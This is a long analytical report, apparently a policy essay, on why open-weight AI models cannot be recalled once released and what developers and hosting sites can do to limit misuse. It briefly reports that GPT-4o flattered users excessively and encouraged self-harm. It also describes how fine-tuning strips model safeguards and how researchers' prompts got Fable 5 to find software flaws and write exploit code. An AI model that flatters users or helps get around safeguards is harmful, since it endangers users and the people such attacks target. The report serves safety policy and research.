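This leverage is incomplete, however. Willison found nine providers offering GLM-5.2 on a single marketplace the day after its weights came out. Feng reported that Alibaba's cloud division and a computing platform with Huawei chips could both run Kimi K3, so customers refused by an American host might find a Chinese one. Customers who rent whole machines from a general cloud company, rather than using a dedicated service, can also load the weights without telling the company which model they belong to.

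Three kinds of technical progress also reduce people's dependence on hosts. The simplest is stronger compression, but even at 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would still need 700 GB, and the rounding would damage the model more.

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has produced larger gains. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had trained on outputs from its own much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, this version scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47% for the version Alibaba had released four months earlier.

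Small models have also improved. In May 2025 DeepSeek did the same with a newer Qwen model of only 8 billion parameters, which scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro, almost the same as the 32-billion-parameter version in January. The memory needed for roughly that performance had fallen from about 16 GB to about 4 GB in four months.

How far this will go is uncertain. In a 2026 talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Ahmad Osman forecast that in about 18 months a single gaming card with 32 GB of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Such a card can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so a model about one-twelfth the size of GLM-5.2 would have to match it. The DeepSeek results make that plausible, but they cover only a fourfold reduction and two tests.

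Developers keep publishing larger models. Regulating hosts may therefore still provide some control over the newest open-weight capabilities, though governments would lose control of each one after a year or two.

### Safeguards, updates and private use

Developers sometimes publish filters alongside a model to block harmful requests or answers, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Training the model itself to refuse is a little more durable, but *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken them. The same paper reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

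Developers are working on safeguards meant to survive modification. Even if these can be broken, removing them could be slow and expensive enough to deter many people. But each model's safeguards need to be broken only once, because whoever succeeds can share the result.

Being unable to force updates matters most when a developer discovers a problem after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. A developer can publish a corrected version of such a model, and many lawful users will switch because they want the improvement, but someone misusing the old version has good reason to keep it.

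Closed models also have weak safeguards that users regularly get around, but their developers can see the requests that succeeded, train a new filter on them and apply it to every user at once. For Fable 5, a closed model released in June 2026, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. Running an open-weight model locally leaves no comparable record, so nobody knows how many people use a particular model for a particular purpose.

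Police can often investigate the misuse of a locally run model even though they can't see it being used. They investigate forgery in a similar way, by finding forged notes in circulation, tracing the people who passed them and searching their homes. When someone posts a sexual deepfake or sends a fraudulent email, other people can see it, and platforms, victims and investigators can respond. This approach works less well when the harm needs no public step until the very end, as with planning a violent attack, or when the user never shares the output. A man who makes sexual images of a colleague and keeps them to himself may never come to anyone's attention.

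### Borders and anonymous holders

A court or regulator can order a company to delete a file from its servers. To have every copy deleted, it would need to know who has one and have jurisdiction over each of them. Peer-to-peer sharing and anonymous accounts make the holders hard to identify, and an order from one country does not generally bind people in another.

Companies also publish their own versions of other companies' models. Less than three weeks after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed version prepared for its own chips. An order against Moonshot AI alone, or an American order against NVIDIA alone, would have left the other company's version available.

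Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the main American export rules also do not cover software that has already been widely disseminated, an exception that fits downloadable models well. According to the essay, giving a foreigner a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, while letting them send requests to the model probably doesn't. If both points are right, the US government has a stronger legal position before a developer publishes weights than afterwards.

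One country's rules can sometimes have effects beyond its borders. Large hosts, payment companies and chip makers do business in many countries and often apply one country's rules everywhere to avoid trouble. Countries also cooperate closely against some kinds of material, above all CSAM. Feng reported that people were debating a US ban on Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3. Such a ban could stop American companies from offering the models, but it would have much less effect on an individual who had already downloaded one, and almost none on users abroad.

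### The closed models that disappeared in an evening

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could withdraw a closed model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations doing defensive security work.

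At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026) that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

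The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With certain prompts, they had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic thought this was too minor to justify withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It tested several other models and found that they could identify the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the order cut off Fable 5 while other models could still find the same flaws.

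Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1, while Anthropic continued to negotiate wider access to Mythos 5.

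By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Every user received the new safeguards, whether or not they wanted them.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, people would have downloaded them about 300,000 times before the order came three days later, assuming the same download rate as gpt-oss-120b. The government could still have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but Anthropic could not have disabled the copies people already had or installed the new filter on them.

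Control over a closed model also has limits. It lasts only while the developer keeps the weights secret, and the LLaMA leak shows that sharing them even with approved researchers can end it. Other developers may also have trained models on the closed model's answers before its withdrawal, and those models would keep working. The legal power to withdraw a model may be weaker than the technical power. The Harvard essay questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and by June 23 someone had sued over the order.

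Customers who lost Fable 5 soon had a downloadable alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and consider the timing deliberate. According to Willison, Z.ai released the model to its paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16. No company can train a model of this size in a day, so the order can have influenced only when and how Z.ai released it. GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5 on a web development leaderboard. People who wanted a capable programming model therefore no longer depended on a company that could switch it off, though the ranking doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was as useful as Fable 5 for cyberattacks.

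### What remains possible without a recall

The six premises show that nobody can reliably recall a popular model that runs on ordinary computers. They also show that nobody can recall the file of a model as large as Kimi K3, although regulated hosts may still keep most people from using it. Removing a model from a website can still help, even though it doesn't reach every copy as a recall must. Removal adds friction, meaning anything that makes a model harder to find or use, and friction helps if it discourages some of the people who would have misused the model.

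Whether it is worth making a model harder to find depends on whom that discourages. Suppose 100,000 people would download a general image generator from its main hosting site, and 1,000 of them intend to misuse it. The site then removes the model. Half of those who intend to misuse it search until they find another copy, but only 5% of the lawful users do. Misuse falls by half, from 1,000 people to 500, while lawful use falls by 95%, from 99,000 people to 4,950. The share of users who misuse the model rises from 1% to about 9%.

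Now suppose the site removes a model tailored to make sexual images of one particular woman, and half the people who want it give up. The reduction in misuse is the same, but almost nobody loses a legitimate tool. Friction is therefore much easier to justify for tailored models than for base models, even though neither can be recalled.

The argument also leaves open whether anyone can prevent a release in the first place. A developer that holds the only copies of a model can keep it closed, but other developers may publish something similar. Given the four-month average lag that Epoch AI measured, one company's decision to withhold its weights may delay public access to a capability by only a few months unless other companies do the same.

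## What developers can do before they release weights

Nobody can reliably recall a popular model, so a developer that wants to limit misuse has to act while it still holds the only copies. It can withhold the weights, release them in stages, filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to resist modification. Developers can combine these measures, which differ greatly in cost and effectiveness.

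### Withholding the weights

A developer can first decide which capabilities would be too dangerous to release, then test the finished model and withhold the weights if the model has any of them. Withholding the weights keeps the model under the developer's control but denies lawful users the benefits of running it themselves.

Tse and colleagues argue that the limit on capabilities should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can judge it together with its filters and monitoring. A developer that publishes weights cannot choose who uses them, so it has to judge beforehand what a well-resourced adversary could do with them.

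### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer first lets a few trusted testers use the model under controlled conditions. It then offers the model to more people through its own servers and watches what they do with it. It publishes the weights only if the earlier stages give it no reason to stop.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. The company first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, citing the risk that people could use its skills for harm as well as good. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example to follow, though Z.ai co-wrote their framework.

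Offering monitored access to a model before releasing its weights gives defenders time to prepare and can reveal uses that the developer did not expect. It may miss the most serious misuse, because a careful criminal can avoid monitoring by waiting for the weights. Weights shared early with selected researchers can also leak, as LLaMA's did.

Technical compromises between closed and open release are not yet practical for large models. A developer could keep part of the network on its own server and let users run the rest, but the two parts would have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers don't know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and control which requests it can process, but current methods can handle only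 tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering training data instead aims to produce a model that never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models learned from the full dataset and others from versions without documents related to biological threats.

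The filter first used a keyword list to flag documents that contained at least two suspect terms. A small AI classifier then screened the flagged documents to determine which to remove. The keyword list flagged fewer than 10% of documents, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

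The researchers measured the result with relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

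O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps covering about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text undid the added safeguards but not the filtering.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This matters less if the user could have found and understood the same passage alone. *Open Technical Problems* notes that nobody seems to have tested how much worse a model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool performs on complex real tasks than a model that has the knowledge.

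OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training the model. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without this reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

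The most likely explanation for the conflict is that a model trained on half of a large dataset still learns most of what it would from the whole, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject. Model size may matter too, since gpt-oss-120b is about 17 times as large as their models and might learn more from whatever a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems* treats the conflict as a sign that success depends on the filter's details, which developers rarely publish.

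Two experiments from 2026 suggest that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams and did not noticeably decline in other subjects.

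*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested models that biologists use to predict how mutations affect proteins. Developers usually publish the weights of these models. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data and increased the model's size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. With the increase in size, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

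However, Maiwald and colleagues could restore the lost performance with less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. They estimated that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

Data could be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology texts they used came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect. Most of the protein data, by contrast, is public. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing information is scarce, and restricting access to that information could make the protection last longer.

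### Which harms filtering can reduce

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for general behavioural tendencies (propensities). Instructions for a specialised laboratory technique appear in a small part of the data, so removing that part leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. But a model needs no special facts to write an insult or go along with a harmful request.

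Earlier studies had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. But Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, models trained on filtered data learned to refuse questions better than an unfiltered model did. Recognising that a question is medical evidently takes much less knowledge than answering it.

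The filter also has to be broad enough. *Open Technical Problems* reports better results from filtering whole fields of science or engineering than from filtering niche topics, perhaps because a model can infer some of what is missing from related material. But a broad filter also removes more material that lawful users want. For example, a model trained without virology material is less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

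Hacking is harder to filter out because an engineer who repairs a software flaw has to understand how an intruder could exploit it, and both learn from the same documents. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes this as a general problem with dual-use knowledge, because keywords can't separate harmful and harmless parts that share vocabulary, concepts and explanations of cause and effect.

When Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking, it barely improved. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and using tools clumsily. Any company that sells a programming assistant will try to correct these weaknesses, and doing so will probably make its model better at hacking. A filter that prevented this would have to remove much of the model's ability to program. Fraud is hard to filter out for the same reason, since writing a deceptive email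 takes little more than the ability to write well.

### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can also try to make a finished model resist modification. One approach, unlearning, trains the model to lose particular knowledge. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing when a harmful subject comes up. During training, some methods simulate attempts to remove the safeguards, so that the model learns to withstand them.

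Safeguards built into models before release have performed poorly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. According to *Open Technical Problems*, inventors of these methods often report that their safeguards survive thousands of examples, but the best last only several hundred training steps when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

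These techniques may still be useful alongside filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using harmful information in a passage they supplied. But filtering and circuit breaking together failed when the researchers both supplied the passage and trained the model further.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the resistance training to an earlier stage. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much further training models with about 1 billion parameters needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

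| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression over document filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. But it was still tiny in absolute terms, since one data-centre chip would take less than a minute to process 2.09 million tokens at the computing speeds Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

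These figures look much worse than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, and a model may get better at that partly by picking up the articles' style. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions. Both experiments used models much smaller than the best open-weight ones.

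A more distant possibility is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training. The developer could then remove that part before publishing the rest, and keep a complete version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

*Open Technical Problems* concludes that developers can only hope to make harmful modification "sufficiently onerous", because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. The burden includes the computing, data and skill required. An $80 computing bill would deter almost nobody, but having to assemble a specialised dataset might deter most people.

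Making a model harder to modify is likely to work better against biological misuse, where few people have the necessary expertise and data, than against sexual deepfakes. Many people want models modified to produce deepfakes and already trade them, and one modified copy can serve many users.

*Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. Documentation for six of them mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, often in a few sentences. None of the documentation mentioned staged release or training to resist tampering. Some developers may have taken these measures without reporting them.

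### Why an irreversible release needs more evidence

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so it should be more certain about a decision to publish than about a decision to withhold, which it can reverse later.

Suppose a model would bring 100 units of benefit a year for five years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also cause 800 units of harm a year. A year of use or private testing would reveal whether it is dangerous.

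| Decision | If the model is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with the option to withdraw | 500 | −700 | 380 |
| Test for a year, then release if safe | 400 | 0 | 360 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 500 | −3,500 | 100 |

If the developer could withdraw the model, releasing it at once would be slightly better than testing it first, because a dangerous model would cause harm for only a year. Without that option, testing first is much better, because the harm would last all five years.

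With the same numbers, a developer needs much more evidence before a release it can't reverse. If it can withdraw the model, immediate release is better than a year of testing when the chance of danger is below 12.5%. If it can't, the chance must be below about 2.8%. Even if a year of tests detected only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 220, which is still more than an irreversible immediate release.

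Delaying a release is worthwhile only while it keeps the capability from people who would misuse it. If they can already get an equally dangerous model, much of the harm will happen anyway. The developer therefore needs to estimate the release's marginal risk before publishing the weights.

### What a pre-release comparison should contain

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most detailed published example. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an adversary could modify the model until it reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

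Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical experts and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and never released them. They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the High level. The biology version scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. In cybersecurity, no version did better than o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level.

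For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most biology tests, at least one of those models already did about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the modified versions of gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 percentage points above DeepSeek's model. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and published the weights. These results date from August 2025, and current models are far more capable.

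The researchers did not modify the rival models as they had modified gpt-oss, so their comparison probably understated what people could already do and overstated what gpt-oss added. They also judged risk only by test scores, although a model that runs on one machine might add more risk than a slightly better one that needs a data centre. OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, made the final judgement itself.

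A fuller comparison would therefore contain:

- the most dangerous version of the new model that a well-resourced attacker could make
- the best existing open-weight models, modified with the same effort
- closed models, including what people can get from them despite their safeguards
- what people can do without AI
- the hardware, data and skill that misuse would require
- the defences already in place, and how soon people could improve them
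- the total risk after release, with a range of uncertainty, as well as the increase

The last item matters because successive open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn.

Tse and colleagues use such an assessment to sort models into three zones that guide the release decision. A developer can publish a green-zone model with standard precautions, should stage or restrict access to a yellow-zone model, and should not release a red-zone model without re-evaluating it first. The assessment has to cover modified versions of the model as well as the original.

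The framework also recommends more scrutiny for models that match or exceed the best closed ones, and less for those well below them. This could become too lenient as closed models improve, because a model well below the frontier today may be more dangerous than the frontier model of two years ago. Tse and colleagues therefore tell developers to review their thresholds periodically. The framework relies on overall judgement instead of a formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

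### When another developer releases anyway

One objection to all these measures is that a single developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model. The objection is more serious when there are more competitors. Suppose four others could publish a similar model this year, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them will is 41%, in which case the first developer's restraint keeps the capability from the public. With ten competitors, that chance falls to about 11%.

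Competing developers' release decisions affect one another. If each developer measures its model against the best one already published, every release makes the next look safer. A developer that holds back its weights denies its competitors that excuse, but also gives them a chance to win its customers.

Withholding a model's weights can delay the spread of a dangerous capability even if it can't prevent it. A delay of a few months would help a software company that can write a fix in weeks, but would do much less for a defence that takes years to build. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when the model would be the first open-weight one with a dangerous capability, and weakest when it only matches what people can already download.

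Filtering has the same problem, because an attacker can choose a competitor's unfiltered model. But it requires a developer to give up much less than keeping the model closed does. If filtering uses under 1% of the training compute and leaves the model's other abilities intact, even a modest chance of preventing serious harm could justify it.

### Older models remain available

The other objection is that safeguards on a new model do not affect the models people already have. Measures taken before release can therefore reduce only the risk that new models add.

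For biological weapons and hacking, that may be most of the risk. The published version of gpt-oss is still available, but it failed at simulated network attacks in 2025 unless it had hints, so its availability is no reason to publish a model that succeeds. Users can improve the old model with better tools or more training, which may narrow the gap between the two.

The objection is much stronger for sexual deepfakes. *Open Technical Problems* lists Stable Diffusion 1.x among the models that researchers have linked to deepfakes. The technical report for this family of image generators dates from 2021 and mentions none of the safeguards discussed here. Developers of new image generators can avoid making abuse more realistic or more convenient, but they cannot stop people from using the old ones.

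## Removing models from hosting sites

Most newcomers who want an older image generator, and the add-ons that make it depict a particular woman, get them from a few websites. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls such sites critical bottlenecks, because a handful of them connect a few developers with a very large number of users.

A hosting site can remove a base model, a model tailored to depict a real person, or a service that runs a model for visitors. These removals differ in how many lawful users they affect and how easily an abuser can get round them.

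### What a site can take down

Removing a base model harms lawful users the most. According to *Deepfakes on Demand*, people were downloading one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month around the start of 2025.

Many abusive models depend on a few popular base models. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models that advertised something at least one major site prohibits or restricts, such as sexual images, copyrighted characters or extreme violence. They found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately. Of those whose makers named a base model, 79% were built on one of three families. Deleting those families would make the abusive add-ons built on them useless to anyone who didn't already have the base model, but it would do the same to every lawful add-on.

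A model tailored to depict one woman is easy to identify when the listing gives her name, and the site can delete it without removing the base model. However, a single re-upload can make it available again.

Shutting down a service that runs a model cuts off all its users at once, because the service never gave them a copy of the model. The operator can instead keep the service open for ordinary requests and block abusive ones.

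When a service closes, its users may still be able to run the same model at home. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a popular open-weight image generator needs 8 GB of graphics memory and a popular video generator needs 24 GB, which many users don't have. Closing a video service should therefore stop more people than closing an image service.

### Why models are harder to moderate than images

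Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that a model is harder to judge than a picture because it is both content and a tool. A moderator can usually judge a picture by looking at it, but a model can reproduce material from its training data, so a site may be hosting illegal or copyrighted content without being able to see it. People can also use a model for things that neither its maker nor the site expected.

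Gorwa and Veale illustrate the problem with the language model GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained it on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser demo. This would have kept casual visitors from trying the model while leaving the file available to researchers, who might use it to study hate speech detection. The company eventually blocked access to the file as well. One user objected that a model is only a tool.

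With image generators, the abuse may come from a combination of files. An add-on that reproduces an actress's face can make an innocent portrait with one base model and pornography with another. A moderator who tests the add-on sees only what it does with the base model and requests used in the test.

The wording of a site's rules also affects how hard they are to enforce. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content created without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. A moderator applying that policy has to work out what a model is for. Since May 2025, Civitai's rule has required moderators to decide only whether a model depicts a real person. That is much easier, but the rule also removes models that people might use for satire, including two of Vladimir Putin.

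### How many models depict real people

Before Civitai's ban, Hawkins and his co-authors used the site's programming interface to collect the details of every model tagged "Celebrity", which produced the count of almost 35,000 in *Deepfakes on Demand*. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

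For a closer look, the researchers searched both Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux, another image generator, in their names. They excluded rarely used models and simple copies of base models, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. About 2,000 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those targeted women. The 96% figure describes this smaller sample rather than all 35,000 models.

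The study relied on metadata (names, tags, descriptions and download counts). The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and inferred sexual intent from words in the listings. Civitai prohibited sexual images of identifiable people, so a careful uploader had a reason to leave such words out. Tags can also be wrong, and download counts don't show how many people used a model or how many images they made. The study also didn't cover models that people shared privately.

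These limits make the total amount of abuse very uncertain. They matter less for deciding whether a site could have acted, because the researchers found the models through the site's own tag.

### Payment companies and the Civitai ban

For years Civitai allowed models of real people as long as nobody used them for sexual images. Some users posted paid requests, called bounties, for others to make models or pictures. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice that Civitai displayed on some bounties for a real person's likeness. The notice permitted only non-sexual, non-commercial images and explained how the person depicted could request removal, but that person had to discover the bounty on their own.

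Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025. The next day, someone added a large number of Civitai's models to an outside archive, according to Wang and colleagues. In May, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned some kinds of adult content and further restricted depictions of real people. Later that month it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media reported that the company's announcement described the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" that had to be complete within the week. Uploaders had a short time to retrieve their files.

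Payment companies can put strong pressure on hosting sites. A site that depends on card payments can't ignore them for long, and a few companies handle payments for a great many sites. They can make the site identify abusers and examine models instead of doing it themselves.

Payment companies have less influence over a site that can earn money in other ways. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its mainstream payment processor withdrew. The paper also cites earlier research in which cutting off payments did little to deter harmful content, because sites and creators found other sources of income. An archive run by volunteers may need very little income.

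Payment companies could also act against people who sell custom models. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 prohibited models to a shared order form and a list of 914 completed commissions. Most of these models were for pornography or copyrighted characters, and the researchers do not report how many depicted real people. But sellers could use the same method for deepfakes, and a payment company could refuse to serve them even if their files were on several sites.

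The drawback is that payment companies make these decisions privately and for their own commercial reasons. Their pressure on Civitai also led it to restrict adult content that didn't depict real people. Unlike a court or regulator, a payment company can end a contract without explaining its decision or hearing an appeal.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai users started organising on the chat service Discord before the ban took effect. They downloaded models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, many under generic names that didn't identify the people they depicted. By July 2025 the Discord group had hundreds of members, and some were sharing software that moved models in bulk.

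404 Media found the more than 5,000 re-uploaded models with help from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich. They had compiled a list of at least 50,000 models of real people that Civitai had deleted. The copies found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of that list, but others may have existed elsewhere.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still available more than a week later. Transformer sent the company a list of models, including some that made sexual images of named celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of them but left others online and did not ban the main uploaders. Its spokesperson asked people to report any material that broke the rules.

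Waiting for reports works badly when uploaders disguise their files. A woman who searches Hugging Face for her own name will not find a model of her with a generic title. The site can find exact copies more easily, because they have the same checksum as the original. Civitai already records a checksum for every model, so it could share the checksums of models it has banned, and other sites could check uploads against them. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of cooperation. Exact matching would miss altered files, but it would catch people who copy thousands of models without changing them.

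The re-uploads also come from few accounts. Among the prohibited models in the outside archive, Wang and colleagues found links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, in 942 collections that belonged to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could review those accounts much more easily than its 2.9 million models. It would still need some care, because a large collection can mix prohibited models with permitted ones. In one collection of 9,982 files, the researchers had identified only 365 as prohibited.

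No published figure shows how many models of real people are still on Civitai. Wang and colleagues found 10,678 prohibited models there as of May 31, 2026, but most of the models in their study generated sexual images of any kind or copyrighted characters. Across all eight sites in the study, they found only 935 models advertised as producing the likeness of a real person.

The 935 models that Wang and colleagues counted are not comparable with the 35,000 that Hawkins and his co-authors counted. Hawkins and his co-authors collected everything under one tag, while Wang and colleagues used keyword searches and counted only models whose listings made their purpose clear. Their method would miss most of the disguised re-uploads. The ban probably reduced the number of models that people can find openly, but these figures can't show by how much.

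Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reports that old bounties for deepfakes, and responses to them, were still on Civitai in early 2026.

### Displacement and lost reach

The evidence that many people get round a removal comes mainly from studies of the places where they gather.

Cui and colleagues collected posts from a 4chan board for adult requests between January and March 2026. Almost all of the sexual models shared there came through a single archive. Hosting sites had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, yet people could still download them. Wang and colleagues found a much lower figure, 12%, among all the prohibited models they had found in an archive, rather than only those shared on a forum.

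Neither percentage measures how often removal fails, because a model that disappeared completely would have no working link for people to share and so would not be in either sample. If hosting sites had deleted 10,000 models and no copies of 9,000 remained, researchers who studied the archive would see only the other 1,000.

Some people also appear to have lost access. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Mentions of models, guides and similar resources rose briefly in July and August, possibly because people who had relied on Civitai were looking elsewhere. But one user complained in July that models of two celebrities had been impossible to find since the ban. Only 3.7% of requests for images or resources were fulfilled, although the software used in the analysis probably missed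 some replies and users may have answered others in private. Even so, many people who can't find a model apparently get little help.

The share of banned models that are re-uploaded can differ from displacement, the share of users who carry on with copies or replacements. As a rough example, suppose 100,000 people a month used the models that a site then banned. Archivists re-upload only a tenth of the models, but they choose popular ones, which 60,000 of those people used. If half of the 60,000 find the copies, displacement is 30%. If another 10,000 users train their own models, it rises to 40%. In either case, the ban still stops most of the users.

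Comparing downloads of the same files before and after the ban, including downloads of the copies, would give a much better estimate. Hosting sites hold most of these figures. Counting new sexual images would be better still, because download figures miss people who switch to another method. Researchers could compare women whose models survived in the archive with women whose models disappeared. If new images fell much more for the second group, that would show that removal works where it is thorough. Researchers would have to account for the archivists' preference for famous women.

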